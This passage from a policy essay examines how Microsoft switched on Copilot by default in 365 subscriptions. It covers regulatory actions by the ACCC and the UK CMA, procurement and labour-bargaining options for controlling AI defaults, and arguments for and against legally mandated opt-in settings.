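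Microsoft had filed its defence by July 2026, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026) by the law firm Maddocks. The company admits that the emails and the post did not mention the Classic plan. It argues that the plan was a temporary "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, and that subscribers were told where to manage their subscriptions. It also points to a blog post from January 2025 that did describe the option.

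Microsoft's broadest argument is that subscribers had signed up for additions like Copilot, because delivering the latest innovations is "the essence of a subscription software model". If courts accepted this in general, a vendor could add almost any AI feature to almost any subscription without asking. Maddocks expects the argument to be hard to sustain. It may explain why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why the company left out the cheaper plan when it told people their options.

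After the ACCC sued, Microsoft wrote to Australian subscribers and offered them the Classic plan with a refund. But people who did nothing stayed on the plan with Copilot, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. The inertia that had kept people paying would therefore have kept some of them from claiming refunds. To undo the effect of the default, a court could order Microsoft to refund everyone automatically, or to move people to the Classic plan unless they chose Copilot.

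The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 29 July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that Microsoft added Copilot for free midway through people's subscriptions, then moved them to a more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out. The Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without.

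Both cases exclude institutions. The ACCC states that its action does not involve business subscriptions, and the CMA is looking at personal and family customers. A company or a ministry has to rely mostly on its contract, on the assumption that it understands the terms it signs.

### Business software in the UK

Another CMA investigation does cover institutions. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow the regulator to set rules for the company's conduct. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products concerned, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). The CMA is concerned about how easily customers can combine Microsoft's products with competing ones or change supplier. It is also examining bundling and the position of Copilot's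 rivals, according to *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026).

The consultation has closed, and the CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the page for its *Proposed decision* (2026). Strategic market status would not change any setting by itself, because the CMA would still have to write rules, consult on them and possibly defend them in court.

If the CMA gave Microsoft strategic market status, it could use the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 to require the company to present default settings in a way that allows users to make informed decisions in their own interests. It could, for instance, make Microsoft ask British administrators whether they want Claude instead of switching it on for them. It may not, because its stated concerns are about bundles, compatibility and choice of supplier, and it could address all of these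 while Copilot stays on by default.

### What public buyers can ask for

A customer as large as NHS England can negotiate with a vendor directly instead of waiting for a regulator, and it can ask for terms that a village school cannot.

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum to US federal agencies, M-25-22, includes contract terms that require a vendor to notify an agency before adding new AI features to a system it already supplies. This requirement applies to later updates as well as the original purchase, so it covers the AI that Open Contracting Partnership found entering governments through existing tools.

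Requiring notice is still weaker than requiring permission, because an agency that receives a notice and does nothing gets the feature, just like any other customer. A stricter contract could state that new AI features stay off until a named official turns them on, and that no update may change this. It could also require the vendor to keep existing functions working when AI is off. Without that requirement, the agency might have to accept AI after a year or two to keep a function it depends on.

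A vendor that sells the same software to everyone may charge more for an exception to its standard terms, or refuse to make one. A small council could get better terms by buying through a central agency, but the agency would then set one default for many institutions. To avoid this, the central contract could require the vendor to deliver new features switched off and let each council decide whether to turn them on.

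### What staff can bargain for

Employees can sometimes influence a default through their representatives. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor how employees behave or perform. Copilot's reports count the prompts people submit, so a works council will often have a say in whether to turn it on and what it records. The council can refuse until the employer agrees to conditions, and an arbitration board decides if they cannot agree.

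This power applies only when the employer can monitor what staff do. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts in a web browser, and the employer had no access to the data. German staff can therefore have more control over an assistant that their employer installs than over one that it merely allows, even if they rely on both equally.

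The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This requirement does not give either group the power to refuse the system.

Screenwriters in the United States negotiated a contract that makes AI use opt-in for both sides, ending their 148-day strike in 2023. A writer may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require it, so the contract protects an individual writer who refuses. The studio must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI.

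A similar term in an office would let employees turn off AI drafts without giving a reason. It would do less about AI used elsewhere in the organisation, since a caseworker's right to ignore an assistant does not stop management from sending a whole queue of claims to an automated system. Screenwriters also had unusual bargaining power, because a long strike leaves studios without scripts. Staff whose work AI can already do would have less leverage in a strike, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

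### Should the law set defaults at all?

Leaving an AI feature off has drawbacks that nobody complains about, because people do not miss a tool they have never had. A law requiring opt-in for the Washington schools' text alerts would have spared parents a few unwanted messages, but students would have failed more courses. Some AI features may be just as useful, and a rule that treated them all as dangerous would delay the benefits.

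Requiring people to choose can also tire them. If a tenth of the 2,500 notices that a large organisation receives each year concerned AI, and the law required an administrator to approve each one, the administrator would face about one decision every working day. Many Europeans already dismiss cookie banners without reading them. Administrators might treat AI notices the same way, and the vendor could still cite their approvals as consent.

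Lawmakers may also not know which setting is right. A hospital, a law firm and a bakery use the same assistant for different things, and a model that was unreliable when Parliament debated a rule may be much better by the time the rule takes effect. A default fixed by law is hard to correct, so the law can create the same inertia it was meant to address.

Vendors do not necessarily know which default is best, and they earn money from one of the settings. If nobody regulates the default, Microsoft or Google still sets it for thousands of institutions at a time. Competition will not reliably correct vendors' mistakes, because the administrators who choose a supplier do not bear most of the harm when an AI system wrongly refuses somebody's benefit. Customers may not ask for a better default either, since the school leaders surveyed by Bergman and colleagues badly underestimated how much defaults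 matter. If institutions find AI hard to give up, wrongly leaving it off by default is easier to correct than wrongly turning it on.

These arguments support different rules for different features. The case for a legal default is weak for a button that shortens emails, because people can judge the result and a bad one does little damage. The case is much stronger when a system makes decisions about people outside the institution, who never see the setting. The law could reasonably require such a system's power to decide to be off until someone with the authority to grant it has done so and recorded why.

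For the large area in between, regulators could avoid dictating the setting and protect the customer's ability to choose it. Some European customers had limited Claude to Microsoft's Office apps, and Microsoft plans to move them to the widest setting. A rule could require vendors to replace a discontinued option with the nearest narrower one. Another could require a vendor that announces a price rise to show the plan without AI in the same message. Neither rule would add another prompt or require a regulator to know how good the AI is.

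Even with these rules, much would still depend on the institution. Administrators who ignore every notice would also ignore fair ones, and regulators cannot tell from outside whether an office that kept its AI on had considered the decision.
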